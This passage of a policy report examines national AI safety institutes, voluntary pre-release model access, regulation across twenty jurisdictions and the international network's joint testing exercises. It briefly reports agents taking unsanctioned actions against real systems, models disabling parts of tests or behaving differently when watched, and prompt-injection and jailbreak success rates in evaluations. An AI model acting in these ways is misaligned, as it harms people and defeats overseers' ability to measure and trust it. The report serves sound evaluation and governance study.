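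That count is too low for Britain, because the same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model. The contrast with the other countries may well hold. For example, J-AISI's account of its year lists guides, tools and meetings but no published results for a named commercial model.

The Japanese and Korean institutes have started to share techniques. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that about 30 researchers and engineers from the two countries met in October 2026 for their first joint technical workshop. The Korean side presented its work on red-teaming models that take images and other kinds of input. Both institutes have also taken part in the Network's joint testing exercises.

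### Britain has more people but no power to compel

Britain's AISI has about 200 staff by J-AISI's count, nearly seven times as many as J-AISI. Its size and early access to models let it do work that the smaller institutes have not yet matched. In one test, it had an unreleased OpenAI model attempt a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network. Money Today reports that the model completed the whole attack, which would take human experts an estimated 20 hours, in two of ten attempts.

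A result like that is more informative than a score on a list of questions because it shows whether a model can complete a long series of steps without help. But two successes in ten attempts is a small sample, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one monitored by defenders.

AISI has also found that the testing itself carries risks. In July 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times across ten test runs. An institute with 30 staff would probably struggle to run such tests safely, let alone often.

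After Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

Despite its resources, AISI has the same legal weakness as the institutes in Tokyo and Seoul. No statute sets out its mandate, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit. It gets early access through agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. It can publish its findings, but it cannot order a company to change a model.

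In September 2026 those agreements turned out to depend on the American government as well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Britain's AI minister then confirmed that the country would keep its early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

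A review before release may last only days or weeks, so a seventeen-day pause could cause an institute to miss a model altogether. Britain could also draw on nearly three years of cooperation with the developers. An institute with a newer and weaker relationship would have less reason to expect the White House to change its mind.

### What voluntary access means in practice

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides which model to hand over, when, and for how long. The institute tests the model and reports its findings to the developer, which then decides whether to fix any problems, delay the release or go ahead. According to Schwab and colleagues, independent evaluators who work under similar arrangements say that their access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to test a model. This schedule favours tests an institute has already built and leaves hardly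 any time to follow up a strange result.

Signing an agreement with a developer does not necessarily bring early access to its models. J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, which it describes in general terms as supporting a trusted AI ecosystem. Five months later, it still wrote that Japan "needs to explore cooperation to conduct AI safety assessments" like those Britain and the United States carry out with companies. South Korea's institute has a memorandum with OpenAI on sharing evaluation methods and benchmarks in high-risk fields, Digital Today reported. Sharing methods is valuable but does not replace testing the developer's models.

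As of August 2026, South Korea's government had no legal or institutional channel for receiving unreleased models, and the science ministry would not say whether it planned one. Japan may be moving faster. Partly because of Claude Mythos, a June 2026 draft revision of its national AI plan called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

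A developer that refuses to let an institute test a model before release breaks no law in Japan, South Korea or Britain. The institute can still test the public version, which is all the Korean institute had done by August. Once a model is public, though, the institute can no longer influence its release, and the developer's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do. If the developer keeps a model for its own use or gives it only to selected partners, the institute may never see it. Refusal matters much less for open-weight models, because their developers publish the model files for anyone to download and test.

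The institute can also make the refusal public, but that could damage a relationship it depends on. Other parts of government have stronger options. Under Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, ministries are to check a system before putting it into service and again after a major model update, so a supplier that won't provide evidence could lose the contract. But the guideline applies only to companies that sell to the Japanese government, and it gives J-AISI no access rights.

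In the EU, by contrast, a developer that ignores a request from the AI Office risks a fine, because the AI Act obliges it to cooperate. But Schwab and colleagues describe these as powers to supervise models already on the market. Even the AI Office may therefore depend on developers' goodwill, or on what they report about their own tests, to learn about a dangerous ability before a model is released.

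### What twenty jurisdictions have written into their rules

The weakness of the institutes reflects the rules around them, which Schwab and colleagues set out to map. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI. They looked at four areas:

- assessing systemic risk
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
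- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and detecting violations
- reporting serious incidents

The team worked only from original texts, not news stories or summaries. When a completed search turned up nothing in one of the areas, they recorded the absence as a finding. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents and confirmed 205 absences. Experts on each jurisdiction then checked the results.

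Most of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas (sixteen according to the study's abstract, fifteen according to its conclusion). Germany probably explains the difference, since it covers two areas with its own rules and all four if EU law counts. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

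Provisions on evaluating or verifying AI are weaker still, and only six of the 136 are binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow for an independent assessor, with some offering both. Most specify a kind of test but do not define a failing result. Only two provisions in the whole sample, one from the EU and one from Britain, call for human uplift studies, which are arguably the most important tests for biological weapons risk.

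The abstract also states that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty to evaluate on model developers. However, the study's chapter on evaluation lists two binding provisions that apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI law. Whether the EU is the only jurisdiction with such a duty therefore depends on how one reads the Korean law.

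Most enforcement powers in these countries belong to organisations other than the institutes. The researchers counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, and nearly half of them have enforcement powers. Most are ministries and regulators that existed before governments gave them any responsibility for AI. Of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four have such powers. Two are in the United Arab Emirates, one is the EU's AI Office, and the fourth is the Kenyan commissioner, a post proposed in a bill but not yet created.

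The study covers only what governments had adopted by 30 July 2026. It records what documents require, not whether anyone complies. It also counts provisions, which measures how much a government has written but is a poor guide to how strict it is. The EU may score well partly because EU law was one of the sources the researchers used to build their categories.

The data also exclude defence and national-security documents and companies' voluntary commitments. A growing share of frontier testing concerns security and is done under voluntary agreements, so a government could have useful access to models and still look inactive in them.

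A language model helped to extract 471 of the 587 records, and 98 of those came from translated text. A researcher checked every record against the source. The team had no strong reader of Korean, German, Hebrew or Arabic, so errors are more likely for South Korea, the country on which the abstract and the chapter disagree. Errors in single records would hardly change the 22 per cent figure, but they could overturn the finding that the EU is alone.

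### Can an institute without powers matter?

Developers know far more about their models than governments do. The optimistic argument is that an institute gives a government its own experts and evidence that doesn't come from the company selling the product. A bank regulator can then raise that evidence with the banks it supervises, a ministry can use it to write contract terms, and a legislature can use it to draft a law. In Japan, J-AISI plans to give technical support to government investigations into deepfakes and copyright infringement under the country's AI law.

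Institutes can also shape rules by helping to write standards. J-AISI staff chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese standards on AI, and they help run Japan's part in the international committee for AI standards. A company might follow such a standard because its customers ask for it, even if the law doesn't require it.

A smaller country could also rely on the powers of a larger jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues describe how a government could record serious AI incidents, sort them by the categories of harm in the EU's Code of Practice, and pass them to the AI Office, which can demand answers from the developer. They add that the better-funded partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda.

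Sceptics reply that all of these routes depend on others taking action. Some critics cited by Kore and Dhawan argue that governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation, since a minister can respond to calls for a law by pointing to a testing body. The critics also warn that a developer can inflate a model's results by training it on the questions in a published test, which is a problem for institutes whose main product is published tests.

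Canada's experience partly supports the sceptics. The country has an institute and a voluntary code for AI companies, but the major frontier developers have not signed the code, and the Canadian expert thought it had little influence as a result.

The optimists seem right about domestic effects. A free testing tool or a published evaluation of a Korean chatbot can help local companies and regulators even if no developer in California reads it. The evidence of influence on frontier developers is much weaker. J-AISI's account of its work up to March 2026 contains no case in which a developer changed a model because of something the institute found. Britain's institute has come closer, identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But it had early access and a staff that the other institutes don't have.

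More staff and early access would help J-AISI and its counterparts, but neither would oblige anyone to act on what the institutes find. A government has to connect its institute to a regulator, a public buyer or a law to create that obligation, and most have not. Canada is building up its evaluation body, yet no Canadian rule requires anyone to report a serious incident caused by a general-purpose model.

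## What has the network of institutes produced, and who uses it?

An institute with thirty staff and no legal powers might achieve more by working with others like it. Since November 2024 the Network's members have run three joint testing exercises, agreed on a list of principles and, in July 2026, completed their first guide to good practice. All of this work is about how to test AI models. The members clearly use one another's methods and tools, but it is harder to show that their work has reached companies and lawmakers outside the Network.

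### Three joint testing exercises

The members designed the exercises mainly to compare methods and treated individual models' scores as secondary. Most of the models they tested were open-weight.

| Date | Subject | Lead institutes | Models tested | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot on maths, reading and languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks |
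| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | About 700 English prompts and over 6,000 translations |
| February 2025 | Hacking skills | Britain | Mistral Large | 130,800 test runs |
| July 2025 | Fraud and data leaks by agents | Singapore | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| July 2025 | Hacking by agents | Britain | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks, usually with ten attempts at each |

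In the pilot, three institutes tested Meta's Llama model on the same benchmark, a fixed set of primary-school maths problems. Singapore's team measured a score of 89.9 per cent, the British team 94.8 and the American team 96.4, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported. The teams then exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's response and in how much working the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

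A second gap, on a reading test, came from differences in method rather than an error. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, so they measured what it could do with good help, whereas the British had given it very little. The members already considered the maths and reading benchmarks too easy to separate strong models. The scores are therefore of little use for judging Llama, but the exercise did show how much three competent teams' results could differ before they compared methods.

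For the multilingual exercise, the members translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, although on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaking was the worst category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time.

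The models often began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful answer anyway. Human reviewers usually noticed this, but the automated grader, a third language model, often passed the answer because of the warning. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. The human marks have weaknesses too, since most languages had few reviewers and the published results come from a single run.

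The members agreed on prompts and software before the hacking tests that February, so they had much less to sort out afterwards than they had after the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarises the lessons about method but gives no scores for these tests. It also warns against using the results to decide whether a model is fit for release.

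The July 2025 exercise was the largest. In the part on fraud and data leaks, agents received a task and simulated tools, such as email or a bank account. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third kind left out a detail the agent needed to act safely. On average the two models passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

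Those figures include agents that failed without doing harm, because they refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools. In English, such breakdowns affected about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The French institute concluded that evaluators should report each kind of task separately, because a single pass rate mixes caution with competence.

Canada's reviewers found the same confusion in Farsi. Hidden instructions succeeded less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because the agents were not capable enough to carry them out. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. Newer agents still have much room to improve in languages other than English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, August 2026), a study from Meta, tested seven of them in ten languages and found that all did worse than in English, by 8.8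 to 18.4 percentage points. Larger models did not close the gap.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short chunks of text), produced almost no extra successes. Running more than five attempts at each task did little to reduce the uncertainty. Faults in the tests may have lowered the models' scores. Reviewers found signs of a faulty test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. One task gave the agent the wrong name for a file, which spoiled four of ten attempts.

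In their detailed results, Seah and colleagues report that one model got worse when they made its output more random, but in their summary they attribute the decline to the other model. Readers who want to reuse that finding have to check the charts.

As of November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues had found no later published exercise by the Network (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Pairs of members have continued on their own. South Korea and Singapore, for example, tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during everyday office tasks (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). But sixteen months is a long time in frontier AI, and the models covered by the Network's own published results are now at least that old.

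### How one model gets two scores

In the February 2025 exercise, Japan's team found that 26.3 per cent of prompt-injection attacks on one model succeeded in English and 63.7 per cent in Japanese. Two institutes testing how easily the same model can be misused could therefore publish very different results just because one tested in English and the other in Japanese.

Part of that gap probably reflects weaker safeguards in Japanese, and part may come from the translation. A translated prompt can keep English names that make it read oddly, or it can fail to test the intended harm in another country. Canada's reviewers found a prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that complied would not have been helping with infringement there.

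Next, the institutes choose whether people or an automated grader will mark the answers. Japan's team compared the two on 400 responses from one model. Human reviewers rejected 81 of them, while the grader rejected 41. An institute that relied on people would therefore report that 80 per cent of the responses were acceptable, and one that relied on the grader would report 90 per cent. The grader never rejected a response that the humans accepted, so it could still be useful for finding the worst cases quickly.

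The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a one-in-five chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries, an institute that allows one attempt will see it fail 80 per cent of the time and may well report that the model can't do the task. An institute that allows ten attempts and counts any success will see it succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, provided the attempts are independent. Neither institute has made a mistake. The ten-attempt figure is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker can usually try again, while the one-attempt figure is more relevant to a company that needs a job done right the first time.

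Mixed results across attempts at the same task were common in the July 2025 tests. On one benchmark of 79 hacking tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of them. Whether the model counts as able to do those tasks depends on how many attempts testers allow.

### The July 2026 guide

The members turned some of these lessons into a guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which they completed around a meeting in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers only existing automated tests of ability, because the members expect new evaluators to start with those.

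An evaluator following the guide first writes down why the test is needed and exactly which ability it should measure. The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks and rejects those that are too easy, too hard or likely to be in the model's training data.

The guide's most specific advice is on how to get a model's best performance without rigging the result. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five for exploration, roughly 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent kept unseen until the final run. Otherwise the evaluator may end up with instructions that suit the questions used for adjustment and few others, which the guide describes as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

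The evaluator should also run several trials of each question, check an automated grader against human marks and keep complete logs, including which company hosted the model, because a model's performance can vary by host. Someone should also read the transcripts, because models sometimes find the answers online or disable the part of a test they are failing, and they may behave differently when a task looks like a test.

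Much of this would have prevented trouble in the joint exercises. But the guide leaves out red-teaming, agents, human uplift studies and tests of what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. These cover most of what governments worry about in frontier models. The guide also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result, so a regulator could follow every step and still not know whether a score of 60 per cent should stop a release.

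The members deliberately left open whether a cheaper, smaller version of a test counts as good practice, and what an evaluator with little money should do first. The French institute has suggested starting with the decision that a test will inform and asking which result would change it. Singapore's institute has written about testing a whole product instead of the model inside it. AISI reports that the Network will next work on guidance for agents, the subject of its exercise a year earlier.

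### From a test method to a rule

The best-documented users of the Network's methods are its own members. Singapore put the translated prompts from the multilingual exercise into Moonshot, its free testing toolkit, where anyone can download them. Members used Inspect, a British toolkit, for the hacking tests. Each exercise improved on the last. In February 2025, the human reviewers could see the automated grader's marks. After Japan's team objected that this might sway the reviewers, Singapore kept the marks on a separate sheet in the next round.

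The guide recommends both toolkits and refers evaluators to a Singaporean "starter kit" for testing applications. This is a modest example of a middle power's method entering a text that the United States and Britain have endorsed. The guide borrows more heavily from the United States. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the American standards agency, takes its three design principles from that draft and refers readers to it throughout. The guide also cites the EU's Code of Practice, which already required tests to be valid and reproducible. Because the Code came first, the resemblance is not evidence that the Network shaped it.

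Outside the institutes, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* recommends the guide to Australian readers. But Australia belongs to the Network, and this government web page doesn't oblige anyone to follow the guide. AISI's announcement describes the guide's intended users but names no company, regulator or standards body that has agreed to use it. The guide was only about five months old in early December 2026, and formal standards usually take years to develop.

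Firmer evidence would be a developer's system card (the report that accompanies a new model) that follows the Network's protocol, a law or government contract that requires it, or an ISO standard that cites it. Supporters have hoped for something like this from the start. Before the first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to seek consensus on standards, especially for the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks, but the 2026 guide covers a much narrower subject.

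For a method to become a technical standard, a national standards body usually has to propose it to an international committee at ISO. Experts from member countries then draft the text, and the national bodies vote on it. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard or write their own. If the European Commission requested the standard and officially recognises it, companies that meet it gain the AI Act's presumption of compliance. The institutes can help with the drafting, as J-AISI's staff already do in Japan. They bring tested procedures and evidence of what goes wrong, which committees often lack.

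The Network's guide could fairly easily provide a standard for how to record and report a test, but not for how safe a model must be, because the members avoided interpreting results altogether. Someone else would have to set the safety threshold, which is the part that would constrain a developer.

The way members publish also limits the pressure on companies. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual exercise but don't say which got which score, and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs. Anonymity probably makes cooperation easier, but it also means that a customer in Nairobi can't tell which model handled Kiswahili badly, and the developer can ignore the finding without embarrassment.

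### What members can tell one another

Institutes can test downloadable models together with few confidentiality problems. Sharing findings about unreleased models is harder. If AISI discovers before a launch that a model can hack into power stations, the governments of Japan and Kenya would obviously want to know. But AISI could lose its early access to models if it passed on a developer's trade secret.

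One proposal for dealing with this divides information by how much damage a leak would do. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the British and American institutes share these by default:

- standards for testing and managing risk
- testing software
- definitions of an AI incident
- lessons about running an institute

They would decide case by case whether to share their detailed test methods and their results for models that are already public. They would normally withhold unreleased models, pre-launch results and companies' technical secrets, though they might share some of these with a trusted ally.

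The reasoning makes sense from the British or American point of view. A detailed account of how to draw out a dangerous ability is useful to attackers, and early results could help a rival company or state. But the other members would receive tools freely and warnings late. The published joint exercises fit this pattern, since they produced prompts, software and lessons about method. However, Thurnherr describes what the institutes should do, and they may share different things in private.

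The institutes have not agreed on what to share about their tests, which AISI listed among the Network's open questions in February 2026. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about a test's purpose and method, in a post on the Canadian innovation ministry (ISED) website titled *What information should AI evaluators share?* It would still withhold test questions about weapons or hacking, and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Knowing a test's purpose and method would help outsiders judge how far to trust a result, but a foreign institute could not repeat the test without the questions.

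More access would not solve everything. The joint exercises support one objection, summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The members had complete access to open models, yet faulty software produced a wrong score, marks depended on the grader, and a misnamed file caused failures. An institute that gets a secret model for three days has less time to catch such mistakes and nobody to compare results with.

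In their 2026 study, Adan and colleagues raise a different objection, about who controls the tests. They recorded what each member did in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Some other members also ran tests, including Australia in both later exercises, but Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the exercise on agents, but Singapore's team ran them and graded the results by its own scheme. Kenya therefore influenced what the Network tested but did not show that it could test a model itself.

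Canada's position suggests that money isn't the whole explanation, but it is impossible to tell from the records whether either country wanted a larger role. The arrangement does have drawbacks. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan reviewers who could best spot errors in Kiswahili did not control the grader. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise and be free to publish.

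### A network or a central body

In September 2026 more than thirty countries, most of them European, called for stronger controls on frontier AI and proposed exploring a new international institution. The institution could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the call for testing but would rather build expertise in many countries and connect it in a network.

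Komaitis takes the internet as a model. No single organisation runs it. One body develops technical standards, others allocate addresses, and security teams around the world handle their own emergencies. After a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, governments, companies and universities set up many such teams and, in 1990, a forum to connect them. On this view, a researcher in Nairobi may notice a failure that an evaluator in California would miss. Common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models would then let other countries rely on the Nairobi result.

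The pilot exercise also supports the case for a network. The teams found the error behind Singapore's maths score because three of them had run the same test separately. A single central laboratory might have published the 89.9 per cent score without noticing the error. Thurnherr makes a related point about research "monoculture", in which everyone uses the same method and so has the same blind spot.

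The case for a central body rests on scale and secrecy. Few countries can afford to run dangerous tests safely, and a shared laboratory could give Kenya access to equipment and staff it could not pay for alone. One body with strict security could also hold confidential results for all its members, with less risk of a leak than if ten institutes shared them. A developer might prefer to deal with one examiner, and a joint request from thirty governments would be harder to refuse than thirty separate ones. The Network has already moved some way towards centralisation, since one or two institutes largely ran each part of the later exercises.

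The internet comparison has a weakness that Komaitis partly concedes. Universities and companies owned the networks they were defending, so their security teams could inspect and repair them, whereas the institutes own none of the frontier models. Connecting ten institutes that lack access to those models would not give them access. The distributed approach seems clearly better for testing public models in many languages, because the expertise is local and repeated tests expose errors. A central body would have an advantage in testing unreleased models only if developers and their governments agreed to give it access. In September 2026 the White House was able to interrupt even AISI's access, so an international laboratory would probably need American consent too.

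## How does one jurisdiction's rule become a global standard?

A jurisdiction can sometimes change what foreign companies do worldwide without anyone else's consent. It sets a rule for what they sell in its territory, and the companies follow that rule everywhere because this is cheaper than keeping a separate version for one market. This route appeals to middle powers, since it requires neither early access to models nor agreement from Washington. But the scholars who described it also set out conditions that a smaller state can rarely meet alone.

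### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that free trade often strengthens health, safety and environmental rules, a pattern he called the California effect. Critics of globalisation expected the opposite, a race to the bottom like the one among American states over company law. A company can register in any state and do business in all of them, so states loosened their requirements to compete for registrations, a competition Delaware won.

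*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how one jurisdiction's rule spreads to others. Exporters have to meet the strict standards of a large, rich market to sell there. Once they have paid to do so, they gain if their own government adopts the same standards, because they can make one product for both markets while their rivals at home have to catch up. Environmental groups want the same law for other reasons. Political scientists call such partners "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and illegal sellers who both favoured bans on selling alcohol.

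Car emissions are the standard example. By 1967 California had its own emission standards and several other states were preparing to follow, according to a National Academies report. Carmakers told Congress that the way they manufactured cars required a single national standard, but California still has the authority to set stricter rules than the rest of the country. Its early use of that authority is a major reason catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, are now standard in cars, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026).

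The carmakers wanted one rule, but a single rule can as easily be weak as strict. The proposals in Congress to replace state AI laws with a federal one could likewise produce a weak law or a strict one.

Bradford's article *The Brussels Effect* (2012), later expanded into a book of the same name (2020), describes the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. This Brussels effect takes two forms. A rule becomes a de facto standard when companies follow it where no law requires it, and de jure diffusion occurs when another government copies the rule into its own law. Bradford sees both mostly as by-products of rules the EU made for its own single market.

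### Five conditions, and what middle powers lack

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford gives five conditions that must all hold for a jurisdiction to set rules for the world through its market alone.

1. A large market. What counts is how much a company sells there compared with elsewhere. An EU directive on toxic metals and recyclable parts in cars hardly affected American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did affect Japanese and Korean ones.
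2. Regulatory capacity. The jurisdiction needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies or shut them out.
3. Strict standards. A company that meets the strictest rule can usually sell everywhere, so a weaker rule has nothing to add. The United States set the strictest consumer and environmental standards until the 1980s, and European firms adjusted to them.
4. Inelastic targets, meaning targets that can't move away to escape the rule. Consumers stay where they are, whereas traders who face a new tax on financial transactions can move their business to another city.
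5. Non-divisibility. Divisibility is how cheaply a company can follow a strict rule in one market and a weaker one elsewhere. If that is expensive, the company has a reason to apply the strict rule everywhere.

If a company can divide its business between markets, a strict rule changes only what it sells in the strict market. Bradford gives several reasons why a company may be unable to do this. Sometimes the law prevents it, as when the EU blocked a $42 billion merger between the American companies General Electric and Honeywell in 2001. American authorities had approved the merger, but two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another.

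In other cases, companies can't follow different rules in different markets for technical reasons. An airline can't fly part of a route under European rules, so the EU's emissions scheme charged for whole flights, even though only 9 per cent of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace. Often the reason is cost. The chemical company Dow made its entire production comply with EU chemicals law, and Estée Lauder uses a single safety standard for 95 per cent of its products.

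Companies can easily vary other goods and practices by market. Film distributors use region codes to sell different versions of a DVD in different places, and an employer can pay a different minimum wage in every country. Bradford expects technology to make more goods divisible in this way, which would weaken the EU's influence. It is disputed whether frontier models are divisible.

A large enough market is the condition middle powers most often lack. Japan may be an exception, since Bradford counts it among the economies big enough to use market access as leverage. Many middle powers also lack regulatory capacity and strict standards, but those depend on political choices a government could change.

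The need for inelastic targets is less of a problem, because people in Nairobi are no more likely than people in Paris to move abroad because of an AI law. Companies could much more easily escape a rule about where they build data centres. Divisibility depends on the product and on what the rule requires, so companies can find it as hard to limit their compliance to a small country as to a large one.

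### A company's choice, with invented numbers

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) breaks the company's decision into two questions: whether to stay in the strict market and, if it stays, whether to sell one version of its product or two. The numbers below are invented to show how the answers depend on each other.

Suppose a company earns a profit of 100 in a strict market before it pays for compliance. Following the rule only in that market costs 20, and following it worldwide costs 50, in both cases on top of what other governments already require. Complying only in the strict market also means maintaining two versions of the product, which costs another 40. Worldwide compliance is therefore cheaper, at 50 instead of 60.

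| Situation | Profit at stake | Cost of two versions | Cost of complying worldwide | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market, second version expensive | 100 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 50 | Complies worldwide |
| Large market, second version cheap | 100 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 50 | Splits its product |
| Small market | 15 | 60 or 25 | 50 | Leaves |
| Eight small markets with one common rule | 8 × 15 = 120 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 50 | Complies worldwide |

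Complying worldwide costs the company 30 more than complying in the strict market alone, so it sells one version everywhere if maintaining a second would cost more than 30. The profit at stake in the strict market doesn't affect this choice. If a second version costs only 5, the company would maintain two versions whether that market is worth 100 or 1,000.

Profit determines whether the company stays in a market. The small market yields 15, which is less than the 20 needed for local compliance, so the company would lose money there even if a second version cost nothing. If a country in that position passes a strict law alone, it may lose the product without changing anything elsewhere.

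A coalition can solve this problem. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, point out that several smaller countries with similarly strict rules might together form a large market. In the example, three countries would yield 45, too little to cover the 50 that worldwide compliance costs, but four would yield 60. The members need a common rule, because the example assumes that a single effort costing 20 satisfies all of them. With eight incompatible rules, the company could have to spend 20 on each market worth 15, and it would leave them all.

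But a coalition has much less effect on divisibility. If the second version costs 5, the company stays in all eight markets and sells a weaker version to everyone else. A bigger coalition helps a little, since fewer customers remain outside it and extending the rule to them costs less.

Countries also need a reason to join early. Genschel and Plümper, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarise, concluded that states are more likely to cooperate on strict rules when a few of them would benefit even if nobody else joined, and when membership becomes more attractive as the group grows. Both conditions held for international rules on bank capital. A common European tax on interest payments needed many countries to agree from the start, and the attempt failed. The first country to join the coalition in the example would be in a similar position, because it would risk losing the product until three others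 followed.

### What the numbers leave out

The company could also stay in the market and break the rule. If it expected to pay only 10 in fines on average, breaking the rule would be cheaper than any form of compliance. Even a large market therefore needs a regulator that can detect violations and impose penalties large enough to deter them.

Firms may also sell a single version to protect their reputation. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford says that some firms could sell different versions in different markets but choose not to, partly to keep a uniform brand and partly because customers elsewhere might conclude that the firm cares less about them than about Europeans. A company that valued its reputation at more than 25 would apply the rule worldwide even in the second row of the table.

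Siegmann and Anderljung also expect companies to adopt a strict rule worldwide more readily when a few large firms dominate an industry, because those firms can adopt it together without any of them losing ground to the others. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. Frontier AI also has few major developers, although they compete hard.

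Real companies also don't know their costs this exactly. The European Commission estimated that its draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to investment in high-risk systems, while a study it had commissioned estimated the added cost at up to 17 per cent of development costs.

Other governments can affect whether a rule spreads. When the EU extended its emissions scheme to foreign airlines, it faced threats that those airlines would buy Boeing aircraft instead of Europe's Airbus. The EU has kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite losing a case at the World Trade Organization and facing American retaliation. A smaller economy would find such retaliation much harder to bear. But voters in a company's home country may also press their government for the same protection that foreigners get.

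### Which routes are open to an institute?

Rules also spread by routes other than market access. An AI safety institute that is not backed by law can use two of them directly, by providing expertise that others rely on and by helping to draft technical standards. The remaining routes need a legislature, a trade negotiator or a government buyer.

Competition agencies in developing countries often rely on EU investigations, which save them the cost of doing their own. An AI safety institute could offer regulators abroad a similar service. It could also show that a test is practical and affordable, which makes it harder for a company to argue that a requirement to run it is impossible to meet. The legal scholar Peter Swire, cited by Vogel and Kagan, calls this the "demonstration effect" of a strict standard. But an institute that depends on voluntary access has less to share than European competition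 officials, whose powers to demand documents and block mergers uncover information that benefits other agencies.

An institute can help write technical standards by having its staff join the committees that draft them, as J-AISI's already do. The EU regularly promotes its product-safety standards at ISO and has influenced the organisation's work. However, a standard can spread widely without achieving much. ISO 14001, which covers how companies manage their environmental impact, spread through trade and investment links, but the research that Perkins and Neumayer review found that voluntary environmental codes typically had little or no effect on the performance of the companies that joined.

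A government can also impose requirements through public procurement. It may not need a new statute, since it can write the requirements into its contracts, and Japan's guideline on buying generative AI is a step toward this. An institute can design the test for those requirements, but a ministry has to be willing to reject a supplier that fails it. If the government buys very little, the supplier can turn down the contract, as the company in the example leaves a small market.

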